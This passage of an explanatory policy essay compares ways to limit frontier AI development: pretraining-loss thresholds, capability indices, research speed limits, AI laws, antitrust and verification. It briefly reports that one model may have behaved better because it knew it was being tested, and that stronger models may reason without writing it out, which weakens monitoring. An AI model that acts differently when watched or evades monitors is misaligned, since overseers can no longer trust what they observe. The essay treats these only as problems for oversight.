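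Those four scores are weak evidence because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. There is also a risk in the other direction, since OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor other models to improve too.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". According to Larsen and colleagues, he also named four problems: comparison between companies, the lack of a link to tests that people can act on, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure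 of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues still think a simple loss limit would be better than nothing. They consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. A loss limit would not prevent that, but companies that had agreed to one could later extend the agreement.

### Capability indices

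An index measures what a finished model can do, which is closer to what people worry about. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once produces a single scale, even if no model has been run on every benchmark.

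A company would have good reason not to make its model look weak on an index, because it would have to make a worse product or lie to its auditors. But it could still test its own model half-heartedly. Kaplan's comparison shows how much the test settings matter. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal setup and OpenAI's in the version open to the public. A limit of 178 would separate the two models, perhaps only because of the difference in setup.

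The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, while Anthropic's version gives it 169.9. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added many private benchmarks, and the two scales are not directly comparable. A shared limit would need one version, with tests that companies could not train for and a neutral party to run them.

An index also gives later warning than pretraining loss, because a company measures it on a finished model, which someone could already steal. Anthropic's most capable internal model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above anything the company had released, so a limit that applied only to public models would have missed it. And since an index is an average, it could stay the same while one dangerous ability, such as knowledge of virology, improved a lot.

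### A speed limit on AI research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. He also argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers now need to study.

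In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

A speed limit would slow progress without capping the level of capability that models reach. Suppose that a dangerous level is two years away, and a speed limit halves the pace of progress and so makes it four. If researchers need three years to make such models safe, the limit has worked. If they need five, it has only postponed the problem, because the rule doesn't require anyone to stop. A limit on loss or capability could stay in place until the safety work was finished.

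The major advantage of a rate limit is that nobody has to know where danger begins. Uncertainty about this ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. Companies that disagree about whether danger begins at a loss of 0.70 or 0.60 could still agree to wait 60 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary wait hopelessly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and extreme levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The longer waits might therefore provide roughly the time that Amodei says could make a difference.

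A waiting period is easy to measure once it has begun, but it is less clear what should start it. Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used the same words and "frontier" meant the best model in the world, a company in second place would never have to wait. It would be better to apply the rule to any model more capable than the company's previous best, or above a fixed level.

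A law could also limit the speed of research directly, but speed is much harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Even evaluators with inside access may disagree about what such data mean. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

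The four yardsticks compare as follows.

| Yardstick | What it tracks | How a company could get around it | Whether outsiders can compare companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The resources that go into a model | Find more efficient methods, or spend compute outside the training run | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Text prediction before reinforcement learning | Rely on reinforcement learning, or train for a different objective | Only on shared text, with a correction for tokens |
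| Capability index | A finished model's average ability | Test its own model weakly | Only with the same benchmarks and settings |
| Speed of AI-led research | How fast models help build their successors | Label capability research as safety research | Waiting periods, yes; AI's share of research, hardly |

### What existing laws and agreements require

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it requires | Can it stop a release? |
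|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Set measurable risk tiers, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Only through the company's own promise |
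| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework that explains its thresholds | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | No |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed in September 2026 | Develop safety standards, and work with outside evaluators | No |
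| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | No |

The AI Act does not specify which abilities are too dangerous. Its compute threshold determines which models get the closest scrutiny, much as a deal's dollar value does in merger law. The safety chapter of the code of practice fills this gap by requiring companies that sign it to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, include at least one tier that their model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. They also promise not to continue developing, selling or using a model if they judge the risk unacceptable. The companies choose the tiers themselves, so the code does not create a common limit.

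Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers extend only to the European market. The act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. This is a serious gap for an AI R&D threshold, because a company could use a model to speed up its research for months without selling it.

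SB 53 covers internal use, at least on paper. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send summaries to the state. They must also follow the framework they publish, so breaking a voluntary promise can become illegal. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to qualify as a large developer.

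The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law.

The two agreements from the autumn of 2026 are weaker. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies had agreed under the White House Accord of September 29 to establish standards and best practices, and that a discussion of perplexity could further those goals. Companies could therefore use the accord to negotiate a limit. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call of November 9 contains no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google,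 Meta, the United States and China did not.

*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) describes Amodei's June plan, modeled on aviation regulation, to let the US government block unsafe releases. Outside experts would have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If the threshold were 10²⁶, however, most of Anthropic's own 2026 models would not have to be tested.

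### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies agree to delay better products, their customers wait longer for them, and a good motive may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress.

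On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about talking to each other. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks.

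An antitrust waiver may be hard to get. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help with easier cases, such as sharing information about incidents or developing a common test. It would help less with an agreement to stop training at a certain loss, because that looks much more like a limit on output.

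Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that companies could "individually" adopt. But such a limit is a unilateral commitment, which a company can drop when a rival pulls ahead. A law would solve both problems because it would bind the companies without requiring them to agree with each other. US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

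### Verification and outsiders

Suppose a data-center chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of that size uses as much electricity as a city, so it would be hard to hide. But 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ in the same time, and there are many more places to put them.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored developers may already have enough. Vladimir Nesov replies that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, monitoring compute will become less effective as methods improve.

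Waiting periods and limits on loss or capability can only be checked from inside a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access for embedded evaluators, who could run the same tests on unreleased models at each company. For a loss limit, Larsen and colleagues would also want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train a model briefly to reveal abilities the company had hidden. This would require more access than companies normally give outsiders, and the evaluators would learn secrets that rivals would want.

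Some developers will remain outside any agreement. Outsiders who are eight months behind would catch up in eight months if the members stopped, or in sixteen if the members continued at half speed. An agreement can therefore work for a while without including everyone, but the members have to use the time well or bring the outsiders in. Amodei wants to preserve the US lead with export controls while seeking cooperation with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

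The lead may also be less secure than it looks. If a limit applies only to finished models, companies will keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A thief could use these methods at once. A member that left the agreement could too, and would quickly make up much of the progress it had given up. Nearly every kind of slowdown has this problem, including waiting periods, because a company has a stronger model ready to use when the period ends. Larsen and colleagues would reduce the overhang by also restricting research on better pretraining methods.

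### Who should choose the limit

The companies know the most about their models, but they also have the most to gain from a limit that suits them. A fixed level holds back the leader and lets the others catch up, while a waiting period for everyone tends to preserve the leader's advantage. A company can also benefit from how it measures progress, as OpenAI would have from a limit on loss per token. This doesn't mean that OpenAI or Anthropic acted in bad faith. If Anthropic is right about its efficiency, its support for a compute threshold of 10²⁵ goes against its own interest.

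Other critics object to negotiating a speed at all. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. Davidmanheim would also start by stopping all training, and would allow it to resume once there were agreed rules. This would put the burden of proof on developers, but someone would need the authority to order and enforce the stop.

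Governments have that authority, but they depend on companies for information. The public did not have OpenAI's loss figures until November 22. A sensible arrangement would have companies supply the measurements, independent evaluators check them, and a public body set the limit and decide when a company may exceed it. Pachocki's proposal does not say who would fill that last role and judge whether the safety milestone had been reached.
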